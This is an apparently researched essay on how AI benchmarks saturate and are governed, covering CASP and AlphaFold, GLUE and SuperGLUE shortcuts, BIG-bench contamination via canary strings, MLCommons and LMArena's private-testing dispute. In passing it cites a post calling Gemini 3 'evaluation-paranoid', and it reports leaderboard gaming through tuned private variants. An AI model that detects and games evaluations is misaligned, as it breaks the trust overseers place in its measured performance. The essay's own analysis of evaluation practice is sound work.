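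DeepMind's 2020 entry, AlphaFold2, had a much larger lead than the original AlphaFold. The original had predicted distances and then searched for a shape that fit them. AlphaFold2 was a single network that went from sequence to structure, so DeepMind could train all of it at once, on structures from the Protein Data Bank, to make the final shape accurate. Its median GDT_TS was 92.4. Even on the hardest targets it usually scored above 80, while the next-best models scored below 60.

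CASP ranks groups by how many standard deviations they score above the mean for each target. According to *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*, AlphaFold2 averaged 2.7 standard deviations above the mean and the runner-up averaged 1.0.

The assessors knew the winner only as group 427, and its models were accurate enough to make them suspicious. One assessor, Nick Grishin, said at a meeting in August 2020 that the group was either close to solving the problem "or they cheated somehow". Lupas's laboratory suggested testing the group on a protein from a heat-loving microbe. The laboratory had held X-ray data on the protein for almost ten years but had been unable to work out its structure. X-ray measurements record only part of the information needed, but a sufficiently accurate model can supply the rest. The organisers added the protein as a target, and the laboratory readily solved the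 structure using group 427's model. The other groups' models were not accurate enough to be good starting points.

This is better evidence than the median score. The group could not have copied or leaked the answer, because nobody had it. The test also doesn't depend on whether experimental accuracy begins at 90 or 95, whereas AlphaFold2's median falls between the two. In 2020, the organisers judged AlphaFold2 competitive with experiment on about two-thirds of single-protein targets. Moult told the conference that the problem was solved for single protein chains.

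Eleven of the top 20 groups on the same target had submitted the output of tFold, a public server run by the Chinese company Tencent, some with small changes. This is a weakness in CASP's rankings, because a good rank can reflect skill at choosing among other people's models.

### Single proteins and complexes after 2020

DeepMind did not enter the 2022 round, but all the most successful groups built on AlphaFold2, which it had made public. They improved on the standard version mainly by generating many more candidate structures for each protein and choosing related sequences more carefully. This raised GDT_TS by ten points or more for about a third of the targets.

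Scores for single proteins changed little in 2022. The large gain was in complexes, where assessors measure how accurately a model reproduces the contacts between chains. The interface contact score, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of predicted contacts that are real with the share of real contacts that were predicted. If 50 pairs of amino acids touch in the real complex, and a model has 50 contacts of which 40 are correct, it scores 0.8. In 2022, more than half of the interfaces scored at least 0.8.

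In 2024, 110 research groups submitted over 128,000 models for 101 targets. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026) report in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that the best models of single proteins were hardly better than those of 2022, even though DeepMind had released AlphaFold3 in the meantime. The assessors split the single proteins into 54 units, and according to *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, for each unit at least one group predicted the fold correctly. Most of the best models scored 90 or more.

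Kryshtafovych and colleagues conclude that, for most single proteins, predicted and experimental structures probably agree as closely as experimental error allows, which would mean this part of the benchmark is saturated. In three cases in 2024, an assessor suggested corrections to the experimental structure after comparing it with computed models.

For complexes, the median contact score of the best models was about 0.8, slightly higher than in 2022, but the targets may have been slightly easier. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* classes more than 30% of the complexes as highly challenging, and each group got only about a quarter of those right. Many involved an antibody attached to its target molecule. An antibody and its target do not evolve together, so their sequences contain no paired changes to show where they touch.

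These two results differ because CASP's reported median of 0.8 uses the best model that any group submitted for each target. A biologist with a new complex doesn't know which group's model is best, and would usually do worse by relying on one program.

### Replacing what programs can already do

A benchmark made of new questions can still saturate if the questions stay equally hard. CASP's organisers have responded by changing the tasks. In 2022 they dropped contact prediction, which had become a routine step inside the neural networks, and the refinement of rough models, because refined models could not match AlphaFold2's. They added tasks on RNA (a molecule related to DNA that also folds), the binding of small molecules such as drugs, and the several shapes that one molecule can take (ensembles).

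For the 2026 round, CASP17, the organizers went further and chose the categories for their difficulty. Single proteins, which had their own category in 2024, are now included only if there is some reason to expect them to be hard to predict. The table lists CASP17's categories alongside the 2024 results that Kryshtafovych and colleagues report.

| Category in 2026 | Results in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Immune complexes, such as antibodies bound to their targets | Poor scores on three of eight targets, even for the most successful approach |
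| Proteins with small molecules | AlphaFold3 placed about half of the molecules to within 1 Å |
| RNA, DNA and their complexes | Neural networks did no better than older methods, and both did badly without a template |
| Ensembles | Accurate models of a previously unknown shape for one target in ten |
| Difficult proteins and complexes | Of 21 single-protein units with a best score below 90, 18 came from proteins of 500 or more amino acids |
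| Estimates of a model's own accuracy | Reliable for single proteins, less so where chains meet |

The small-molecule category also tests whether programs can predict how tightly a molecule binds, which matters for choosing drug candidates. In 2024 the rank correlation between predicted and measured binding strength was 0.42, so the predictions put two randomly chosen molecules in the right order about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions didn't improve after the organisers gave the teams the true structures.

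Some of the choices for 2026 are based on little evidence. CASP17 lists membrane proteins as a weakness of current methods, but in the previous three rounds models of membrane proteins were as accurate as those of other proteins. Those rounds included only 15 membrane units, which may be a reason to test more of them.

When asking laboratories for targets, the organisers told them that, as a rule of thumb, a structure AlphaFold3 can model well is probably not a "CASP-grade challenge". This keeps the test hard but makes the scores more difficult to interpret. A drop in the average score in 2026 would not necessarily mean that programs had got worse. Choosing targets this way could also put programs that rely on AlphaFold at a disadvantage against programs with different weaknesses. Even before AlphaFold2, CASP's targets were harder on average than a random sample of newly solved structures,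 according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, so CASP scores tend to understate how well a program would do on a typical protein.

The narrower choice also makes targets harder to find, and CASP never had many. The first sixteen rounds used about 1,300 targets, or some 80 per round, compared with ImageNet's 100,000 test images. In 2024 there were only eight immune complexes, so each one accounted for 12.5 percentage points of a group's success rate. A separate project, CAMEO, tests prediction programs continuously on each week's new entries in the Protein Data Bank. It gets results faster but doesn't have CASP's independent assessors.

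### The 2026 round

CASP17 released its first targets in the last week of April 2026 and had closed to predictions by 11 September. Partway through the season, CASP counted 269 registered groups, of which 186 had submitted a total of 25,945 models. It had released 35 RNA targets by then, compared with 12 in all of the 2022 round.

The organisers planned to post the assessment the day before the conference, which opened in Rome on 30 November. Mao and Yang (2026) gave an early account of the results in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. A joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in single proteins, in complexes overall and in immune complexes. It also came first in predicting how many copies of each chain a complex contains, and in several rankings for estimating accuracy. The team's system, EnsembleFold,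 runs several prediction programs side by side and selects among their models.

That approach fits the pattern of 2024, when some group had a good model for almost every target, but no group had good models for all of them. Mao and Yang got their information from the Tianjin centre, one of the winners, and they give ranks without scores. The organisers created the immune complex category to find out whether programs can now predict these complexes reliably. A first place cannot settle that question, because it shows only that the team did better than its competitors.

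### The 2025 funding crisis and Google DeepMind

For more than a decade, CASP's main funding was a grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to the University of California, Davis, which runs the CASP website and processes the models. The NIH record *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)* lists $638,990 for the 2024 fiscal year. At that rate, a two-year round costs about $1.3 million, or roughly $13,000 per target in 2024. This excludes the experiments that determine the target structures, which the laboratories pay for.

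CASP's funding lapsed when the grant period ended on 31 May 2025, and its staff received dismissal notices. Google DeepMind then made a one-time gift, and the 2026 round went ahead. The NIH institute that gave the old grant is still listed as the sponsor on CASP's website, but the site lists no amounts for 2026.

The gift creates an obvious conflict of interest. DeepMind owes much of AlphaFold's reputation to CASP, and two of its scientists, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold2. Most CASP competitors now use DeepMind's software. Jumper is also on CASP's scientific advisory board, and CASP's website lists his affiliation as Google DeepMind. That tie has since weakened. Scientific American reported in August 2026 that DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team and that Jumper had announced in June that he was moving to Anthropic, another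 AI company (*DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed*).

Like Jumper, board member David Baker of the University of Washington has an interest in the results, because his group developed the rival program RosettaFold. Grishin, who has served as an assessor, is also on the board. Most experts in the field also compete, so it would be hard to fill the board with outsiders.

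CASP's rules leave a sponsor little influence over the scores. The answers come from dozens of laboratories that do not work for CASP, and the assessors see only group numbers. The organisers have also enforced the rules when DeepMind was involved. In 2022, standard versions of AlphaFold2 did clearly worse than the best groups, and the organisers asked DeepMind why. DeepMind ran the targets itself and roughly matched the best groups, but the organisers left those results out of the official figures because DeepMind had not entered the contest. This happened three years before the gift, so it is better evidence of the organisers' habits than of how they treat a sponsor.

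A sponsor or board member could have more influence over the choice of categories, since a company would benefit if CASP tested what its program does well. There is no sign of this in the 2026 list, which concentrates on AlphaFold's weaknesses, and the request for targets is for structures on which AlphaFold3 fails. However, the rules that protect the scoring do not cover the choice of categories, and the people who choose them also have to raise the money for the 2028 round.

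## GLUE and SuperGLUE: suites of language tasks that models outgrew

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) averages results on nine language tasks into one score, whereas ImageNet and CASP rank programs separately in each category. A program beat the human score on GLUE within 15 months of its release in April 2018. About 18 months later, another program beat the human score on SuperGLUE, its harder successor. Leading programs of the period still made basic mistakes about who did what to whom, which the combined score did not show.

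### Nine borrowed tasks

In 2018 most language programs did one job, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) created *GLUE* to encourage programs that could do many. The team, from New York University, the University of Washington and DeepMind, chose nine existing English datasets, mostly by other researchers, because the field already accepted them as hard and interesting, so the team did not have to persuade rivals to adopt new tasks.

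In two of the tasks, a model reads a single sentence and judges whether it is grammatical or whether it reviews a film favourably. In three, the model judges how close two texts are in meaning, for example whether two questions on the website Quora mean the same thing. In the other four, it judges whether a second text follows from a first, which researchers call natural language inference.

One of the inference tasks, RTE, uses sentences from news and Wikipedia. In one item, the first sentence reports that Dana Reeve, the widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died of lung cancer. The second is "Christopher Reeve had an accident." The right answer is that the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. But the second sentence is true, so a program that relies on outside facts about Reeve will get this item wrong.

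Another inference task, WNLI, tests whether a program can tell whom a pronoun refers to. Suppose a text says that Mark told Pete many lies about himself and Pete put them in his book, then says, "He should have been more truthful." The program has to judge that "Mark should have been more truthful" follows from the text and that "Pete should have been more truthful" doesn't. Grammar allows both readings, so the program needs to connect lying with truthfulness.

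Competitors ran their programs on the test items and uploaded the answers to a website, which scored them and took a plain average over the nine tasks. They could submit twice a day, compared with twice a week for ImageNet. Only four of the tasks had test labels that had never been public, so hiding the labels gave less protection for the other five.

The team also wrote 1,100 diagnostic items that didn't count towards the average. Each is tagged with the feature it tests, such as double negation. For example, "I have never seen a hummingbird" implies "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", but the second sentence doesn't imply the first.

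### Why general models did well

GLUE's largest task has 393,000 labelled training pairs and WNLI has 634, but each counts for a ninth of the score. A program can't learn English from 634 pairs, so it needs knowledge from elsewhere to do well. Wang and colleagues included small datasets for this reason. In their tests, one design scored 66.5 when they trained a separate copy for each task and 70.0, the best of their baselines, when they trained a single network on all nine.

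The models that soon led GLUE learned mostly from ordinary text. Google's BERT, released in October 2018, first learned to fill in words blanked out of a huge collection of text. Its developers then trained it briefly on each task, a step called fine-tuning. *BERT* (2018) reports a GLUE score of 80.5, against 72.8 for GPT, an earlier OpenAI model that also learned from plain text first.

GLUE suited this kind of model well, because developers could train it once, adapt it to all nine tasks with little extra training and report one number. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, checked the papers with more than 500 citations on improving such models, and found that all of them reported GLUE results. They also argue that GLUE favoured the Transformer, the type of network behind BERT. Seven of the nine tasks involve a pair of texts, and a Transformer can compare each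 word in one text directly with each word in the other. A different but equally reasonable choice of tasks might have made other designs look better.

### The human score and the task that decided it

Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, measured how well people do on GLUE. They hired non-expert workers online, who read short instructions for a task and practised on 20 examples. Workers who got at least 65% right could continue. Five workers then labelled each of 500 random test items per task (145 for WNLI), and their majority answers scored an average of 87.1 across the tasks.

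Nangia and Bowman called their estimate of human performance conservative. On the grammar task, the workers scored 66.4, while linguistics doctoral students in an earlier study had scored 71.3. The workers did worst relative to the programs on the Quora questions, where the programs had 364,000 training examples and Nangia and Bowman could not find a simple rule behind the official labels. On items where all five workers agreed, the human lead over BERT was 10.2 points, compared with 6.6 overall.

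The best program in May 2019, a variant of BERT that Nangia and Bowman call BigBird, scored 83.9, which was 3.2 points below the workers' score. The gap came entirely from WNLI, where BigBird scored 65.1%, the same as always giving the most common answer, and the workers scored 95.9%. On the other eight tasks, BigBird averaged 86.2 and the workers 85.9 (with a slightly different version of one task).

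WNLI had only 146 test items. Sentences from its training data also reappeared in the data used for tuning models, often with the opposite answer, so a model that memorised them could do worse than chance. BERT's developers left the task out of their own average. Several teams later found a way to generate more training examples, and accuracy rose to 90.4%.

That gain alone is worth 2.8 points on the GLUE average. By early July 2019 a model called XLNet had reached 88.4, which was 4.5 points above BigBird and 1.3 above the human score. Much of the gain that took models past people therefore probably came from one technique on one very small test. XLNet beat people on only four of the nine tasks. On the diagnostic items, where 0 means guessing and 1 is perfect, the best programs scored 0.42 and people 0.80.

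### SuperGLUE

Several of GLUE's creators were already preparing a replacement. For *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) asked other researchers for tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do but current programs could not. They received about 30 proposals, tested the suitable ones on BERT and human workers, and chose eight tasks. RTE and a repaired version of the pronoun task came from GLUE. The new tasks included questions about whole paragraphs.

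Wang and colleagues rejected some proposed tasks because of their licences or complicated formats. But most submitted tasks failed because BERT already matched the majority answer of human workers, according to *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021), whose co-author Samuel Bowman helped create both GLUE and SuperGLUE. Even in 2019, it was hard to find tasks that were easy for people and hard for programs.

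The new suite limited users to six submissions a month. It also required them to cite the original datasets, because the creators of a suite can easily get credit for other people's data. Eric and Wendy Schmidt and Samsung helped pay for the work, and DeepMind paid for hosting. DeepMind and Facebook had researchers on the team. As with ImageNet, automatic scoring limited their influence on the results, but not on the choice of tasks.

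The table lists the main scores on both suites.

| Date | Suite | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | GLUE | Best first baseline | 70.0 |
| October 2018 | GLUE | BERT | 80.5 |
| May 2019 | GLUE | BigBird | 83.9 |
| May 2019 | GLUE | Human workers | 87.1 |
| July 2019 | GLUE | XLNet | 88.4 |
| 2019 | SuperGLUE | BERT with extra training | 71.5 |
| 2019 | SuperGLUE | Human workers | 89.8 |
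| January 2021 | SuperGLUE | DeBERTa, single model | 89.9 |
| January 2021 | SuperGLUE | DeBERTa, several models combined | 90.3 |

*DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Microsoft model of the same name, the first single model to pass the human score on SuperGLUE. Its lead of 0.1 points means little because the human score is imprecise. According to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), SuperGLUE's creators tested people on only four of the eight tasks, using 100 items for each, and took the other four scores from other papers. On one of the tasks they tested, yes-or-no questions about a passage, people got 89%. With 100 items, the 95% margin of error is about six points either way, so error on this task alone could move the eight-task average by about 0.8 points, more than DeBERTa's lead.

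*Dynatask* (2022) reports that MNIST and ImageNet took several years to saturate, while GLUE and SuperGLUE took about a year. Measured by when programs passed the human scores, GLUE took closer to 15 months and SuperGLUE closer to 20.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Raji and colleagues point out that GLUE and SuperGLUE were introduced as tests of general-purpose language understanding, which suggests that a high score is progress towards language understanding as a whole. But programs could get many of the answers right without such understanding.

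Crowdworkers wrote the second sentence of each pair in GLUE's largest inference task, MNLI. People who write many such sentences fall into habits, such as using "not" to contradict the first sentence. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) describes a simple program that was given only the second sentence of each pair. Without the first, it should have done no better than guessing, which is right about a third of the time. It got about 53% on MNLI and 67% on SNLI, an older dataset of the same kind.

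GLUE's creators knew about this problem and ran the same check on their diagnostic items, where such programs got only 33% to 36%. These items, which did not count towards the score, were thus free of the clues found in the largest inference task.

Having language models write the sentences doesn't solve the problem either. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a program trained only on second sentences written by people was right on 72% of other human-written items and 88% of items written by GPT-4. GPT-4's sentences seem to follow similar patterns to people's, but more regularly.

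*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) studied a shortcut that uses both sentences. In MNLI's training data, when all the words of the second sentence appear in the first, the second usually follows from the first. This rule holds in 2,158 cases and fails in 261. A program could do well by looking for shared words and ignoring their order.

McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS to find out whether programs did this. It has 30 sentence templates with 1,000 pairs each, and the shortcut gives the right answer for half the pairs. They used only verbs that were common in the training data, so that unfamiliar words could not explain a failure. They tested a smaller version of BERT trained on MNLI, where it scored 84%. The table gives its accuracy on HANS for three forms of the shortcut.

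| The program assumes the second sentence follows if it … | Example where this is wrong | Accuracy where the shortcut works | Accuracy where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the first | "The doctor was paid by the actor." "The doctor paid the actor." | 95% | 16% |
| is an unbroken stretch of the first | "The doctor near the actor danced." "The actor danced." | 99% | 4% |
| is a complete grammatical unit of the first | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." "The artist slept." | 98% | 16% |

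Guessing would give 50% accuracy throughout, but BERT got every item wrong where the second sentence only swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

Some of the HANS sentences are awkward, and crowdworkers got only 76% right. Their accuracy was almost the same whether or not the second sentence followed from the first, though, so they were not using the shortcut. Three people trained in linguistics averaged 97%.

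McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to nearly 100%, but its MNLI score rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%. A program that relied on the shortcut therefore scored almost the same on MNLI as one that didn't. But BERT may partly have memorised the templates. When they left some sentence types out of the extra training, BERT handled some of these correctly but got 0% on certain passive sentences.

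### How averaging picks the winner

The WNLI case shows how much one task can affect an average. In a simpler example, program A scores 90, 90 and 60 on three tasks, for a mean of 80. Program B scores 85, 85 and 73, for a mean of 81, so B wins. If the organisers drop the third task, A leads by 90 to 85. A also wins if they keep all three tasks but average the programs' ranks instead of their scores, because it comes first on two of them. Someone who only needs the first two tasks should choose A whatever the overall ranking.

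Even when a plain average weights every task equally, the tasks on which programs differ most have the greatest influence on the ranking. SuperGLUE's creators chose equal weights because they had no fair way to choose others. No alternative is obviously better. Averaging ranks, for example, ignores whether a program won by one point or by twenty.

To measure the effect on SuperGLUE, Dehghani and colleagues recalculated the ranking of 55 models using different subsets of its eight tasks. The 70 possible sets of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different orderings of the top three. Many of the models were variants of the same basic design, so the leaders were easy to reorder. But the other 49 models never came first. Like ImageNet, SuperGLUE was better for identifying a group of strong models than for choosing the best one.

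### Better tests, or tests that keep changing

Bowman and Dahl propose four criteria for a language benchmark. A high score should require real ability at the task, the labels should be correct and unambiguous, the test should detect differences that matter, and it should not reward programs for harmful social biases. In 2021 they knew of no broad benchmark for a difficult language task that met all four.

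Ambiguous items can make programs look better than people. For example, most Americans would say that "Ed ate a burrito" does not imply "Ed ate a sandwich", but some people would disagree. A program can learn from the training data which answer most labellers give, while a person gives their own opinion. The program may then score higher without understanding the sentence any better. Bowman and Dahl cite a finding that about a fifth of the items in several inference datasets are significantly ambiguous.

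The third criterion gets harder to meet as programs improve. A few thousand test items are typically enough to detect a rise in accuracy from 80% to 81%. A rise from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of the remaining errors, but detecting it takes about a hundred times as many items.

Others decided to keep replacing the questions. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), people wrote inference items designed to fool an existing model, over several rounds. This largely removed the clues in the second sentence, but in the last two rounds a strong model that saw both sentences got only about 43%, hardly better than one that saw only the second. *Dynabench* (2021) introduced a platform for collecting such items, with people and models working in the same loop. (Volunteers tried breadth instead and contributed many more tasks to a suite called BIG-bench.)

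Bowman and Dahl object that organisers build in low scores when they choose items that a particular model gets wrong. A new model can then do better just by making different mistakes from the old one, and the test may no longer cover skills that the old model had. CASP runs a similar risk when it prefers proteins that AlphaFold3 cannot model.

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, proved that progress from this kind of renewal can stall after three rounds. They assume researchers can always train a program whose error on the current data is below some limit, say 1%. Annotators then find the cases the program gets wrong, the organisers mix these into the data, and researchers train a new program on the mixture. At the end, the programs decide each case by majority vote.

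The early rounds reduce error a lot. Suppose the first program is wrong on 1% of cases. Those cases make up half of the data in the second round, so a second program with an overall error of 1% is wrong on at most 2% of them. Both programs are therefore wrong on at most 0.02% of all cases. With a third program, the majority is wrong on at most about 0.1%. In general, the error after three rounds is on the order of the square of the limit on each program's error.

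More rounds may bring no further improvement, because each earlier round becomes a smaller share of the data. If the data consist of 100 equal parts, a program can get every example in one part wrong and still meet a 1% error limit. Shirali and colleagues show that in some cases no number of rounds reduces the error below the order reached after three.

Wrong labels make this worse. If a program is really wrong on 1% of cases and another 2% are mislabelled, about two-thirds of its apparent failures are labelling mistakes, which the organisers will add to the next round. Running several sequences of rounds and combining the results can reduce the error further but takes far more resources.

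The proof shows only that stalling can happen, though it also occurred in simulations on two popular datasets. Because the proof concerns data used for training as well as testing, it applies less directly to CASP, where new targets serve mainly to score programs, or to a forecasting contest with new questions in each round.

### General tests in 2026

By 2021, Bowman and Dahl considered all eight SuperGLUE tasks effectively saturated. Later popular broad tests are also near their ceiling. By January 2026, language models were scoring more than 90% on MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which left little room to compare the best of them. Some researchers have therefore turned to expert-level academic questions in dozens of subjects. SuperGLUE excluded tasks that needed specialist knowledge, so the newer questions test something different from everyday language understanding.

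Harder questions alone do not solve the problem that HANS revealed, because a program can still answer them correctly by using shortcuts. Organisers could also give credit only when a program answers several close variants of a question correctly, since a shortcut will often fail when the wording changes.

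## Benchmarks run by volunteers, consortia and companies: BIG-bench, MLCommons and LMArena

GLUE and SuperGLUE used data and ideas from other researchers, but their creators chose the tasks. Other shared tests involve more people in such decisions. Hundreds of volunteers wrote and reviewed the tasks in BIG-bench. MLCommons is a consortium in which companies that make AI products help write the rules for testing those products. LMArena, a website now called Arena, ranks language models by its users' votes and has become a company that sells evaluations to the developers whose models it ranks.

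| | BIG-bench | MLCommons | Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who adds tasks | Anyone, by public submission | Working groups of members | Every user, with each prompt |
| Who decides | Reviewers, in public | Working groups, under written rules | Voters choose the winners; the company chooses which models appear and how often |
| Who pays | Volunteers give their time; Google hosts the project | Mainly member companies | Investors and customers, including AI developers |
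| Who sees the answers | Everyone | Everyone for the speed tests; the official safety prompts are hidden | There are no official answers, but developers receive users' prompts |

### BIG-bench: open to volunteers and to training data

Contributors submitted tasks for BIG-bench (the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark) through GitHub, a code-sharing website, and others reviewed them. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) counts 450 authors from 132 institutions and 204 tasks, which ranged from physics problems and logic puzzles to tests for social bias. When the suite came out in June 2022, its creators called it a "living benchmark" and planned to keep accepting new tasks (Synced, 2022). But when the code index Ecosyste.ms checked the project in March 2025, nobody had changed it since July 2024. Contributors could earn authorship of a prominent paper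 by writing a task, but there was probably no similar reward for maintaining the suite.

Because the review was public, the answers were public too, which made contamination likely. The organisers therefore put a canary string in the task files. This is a long, random sequence of characters that appears nowhere else by chance, so developers can search their training data for it and remove every document that contains it. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that this method works only if developers know about the string and choose to act on it.

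Several models can reproduce the string. *reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists GPT-4, three versions of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* concludes from this that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. No model could guess the string, so these models must have seen documents that contained it. Those documents were not necessarily BIG-bench tasks, because other benchmarks and blog posts about AI evaluation also contain the string. Dave Orr of Google confirmed that the company doesn't filter by the string and instead looks for the text of benchmark questions. That kind of filter would remove a copied question even if the string was missing, but would keep a blog post that contained only the string. A model's ability to reproduce the string therefore shows that its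 developer did not follow the organisers' procedure, but not how much any score benefited.

Researchers soon stopped using most of the suite. In 2022 another team selected 23 of its tasks as BIG-Bench Hard, using criteria listed in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023). The team dropped tasks that had more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples or no human score, and tasks that a program could not mark by multiple choice or exact match. It then dropped those on which the best model already beat the average human rater. Only this last criterion concerned difficulty, while the others removed tasks that were awkward to run or compare. The organisers could have avoided such tasks by setting stricter requirements for submissions, though they might then have received fewer.

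Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) report in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* that by early 2025 the best models scored over 90% on the hard subset and developers had stopped reporting it. They also found flaws that the public review had missed. Eight of the 23 tasks had only two possible answers and another five had at most five, so guessing on those 13 alone would give an average of at least 22% over the whole set. In a task on recognising shapes from drawing instructions, the answer was "triangle" whenever the instructions contained exactly three commands to draw a line.

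Kazemi and colleagues replaced each of the 23 tasks with a harder one, and kept revising the new tasks until two of Google's models scored below 70% on each. This method is open to Bowman and Dahl's objection that such a test penalises the models used to build it. In February 2025 the best general-purpose model scored 9.8% and the best model specialised in reasoning scored 44.8%. These scores are harmonic means, which weak results pull down sharply. A model with 80% on one task and 20% on another has a plain average of 50% but a harmonic mean of 32%. The replacement has 20 authors, all affiliated with Google, so the successor to a community project came from a single company.

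### MLCommons: rivals check each other's results

MLCommons is a non-profit consortium, founded in 2020, whose members include chip makers, cloud companies, AI developers and universities. Its best-known benchmark, MLPerf, dates from 2018 and measures how fast computer systems train and run AI models. In the training tests, the score is how long a system takes to train a given model to a set level of quality.

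A chip maker could get a better time by training an easier model. MLPerf therefore has a closed division, in which everyone uses an equivalent model under the same rules, and an open division, which allows more changes. Entrants must supply their code, and they can review one another's entries and object to rule violations before MLCommons publishes the results. Competitors thus do the checking that independent assessors do in CASP. They know the technology and have a strong motive to find a rival's violation.

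This kind of review works well against cheating by a single company. It works less well against a choice of tasks that suits most of the large members, because those companies help choose the tasks. Companies also decide which tests to enter and can withdraw an entry before publication, so a gap in the table may mean that a system did badly or that nobody tried it.

In December 2024 MLCommons released AILuminate, which measures how often a chatbot gives unsafe responses to prompts in 12 categories, including violent crime, self-harm and privacy. MLCommons provides some prompts for practice and keeps the official ones hidden. Language models judge the responses, and the chatbot gets one of five grades, from poor to excellent. Most of the grades compare the chatbot's rate of unsafe responses with that of reference models, so a middling grade means only that the chatbot is about as safe as those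 models.

Google, Meta and Microsoft belong to MLCommons and make the kind of models AILuminate tests. As members, they can influence the hazard definitions, but hidden prompts and a common grading method make it harder for any of them to improve its own grade.

### LMArena: a ranking by public vote

Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A user types a prompt, two unnamed models respond, and the user votes for the better response or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Users keep writing new prompts, so a model can't simply memorise a fixed test set.

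The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. On the scale that Arena uses, the chance that voters prefer model A to model B is

*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

where *R*_A and *R*_B are the models' scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 100 points means 64%. Arena finds the scores that best fit all the votes, which allows it to compare models that have never met, and gives more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one.

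The scores measure what voters like, and a developer can tune a model for that. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, customised for human preference, that differed from the version it released. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena also added the released version to the site and published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results so that people could judge for themselves.

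### The charges in "The Leaderboard Illusion"

Later that month, in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused the site of favouring a few large companies. They combined several sources covering 2 million votes and 243 models. Many of them worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. The paper later appeared at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and the abstract of that version still includes the charge of undisclosed private testing.

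Singh and colleagues charged that some companies could test many unreleased versions of a model under code names and publish only the best score. For January to March 2025, they counted 27 such versions from Meta, all shortly before the release of Llama 4, and ten from Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

As in the Baidu case, the best of many scores is partly due to luck. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of roughly 6 points, so the best of 27 identical models would on average look about 13 points better than it was. Singh and colleagues reported much larger effects from a simulation, but their figures are inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the result depended on how much variation the researchers had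 assumed. It estimated a gain of about 11 points for 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is close to what the simple calculation gives.

As an experiment, Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model on the site. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model came out 38 points apart, with nine models between them. LMArena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference between their scores was noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that is allowed to publish the higher of two scores benefits from this noise.

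In that second case, part of the difference may be real, and a company that picks the higher-scoring version may be picking the one voters prefer. LMArena considers this good, since a benchmark should help developers find their best model. But a developer who can try only one version may rank below a rival whose models are worse on average.

It is disputed whether all developers had the same opportunity. LMArena said that any developer could test as many versions as the site's systems could handle, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. It also said that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. LMSYS (2024), from the group that then ran the site, does include a section on such models. But LMArena promised in its reply that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers may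 test several versions, which suggests that the old policy had not made this clear.

### Who gets the users' prompts

Private testing also gives developers data on what voters ask about, because a developer can receive the user's prompt each time its model takes part in a comparison. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. A model from either company took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the highest figure for the small company Reka was 3.3%. Developers who ran their own models could collect every prompt sent to them, but those whose models ran on someone else's computers might have to request access to 20% of the data.

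LMArena objected that the paper put the share of open models at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions. The paper separates fully open-source models (8.9% in its current text) from models whose developers publish only the trained weights (29.7%). The two categories add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data to measure how much Arena data help. When they raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70%, the win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as judge, so it cannot show how human voters would react. The experiment shows that the data help on the kind of questions Arena users ask, but not how many points a developer would gain on the leaderboard.

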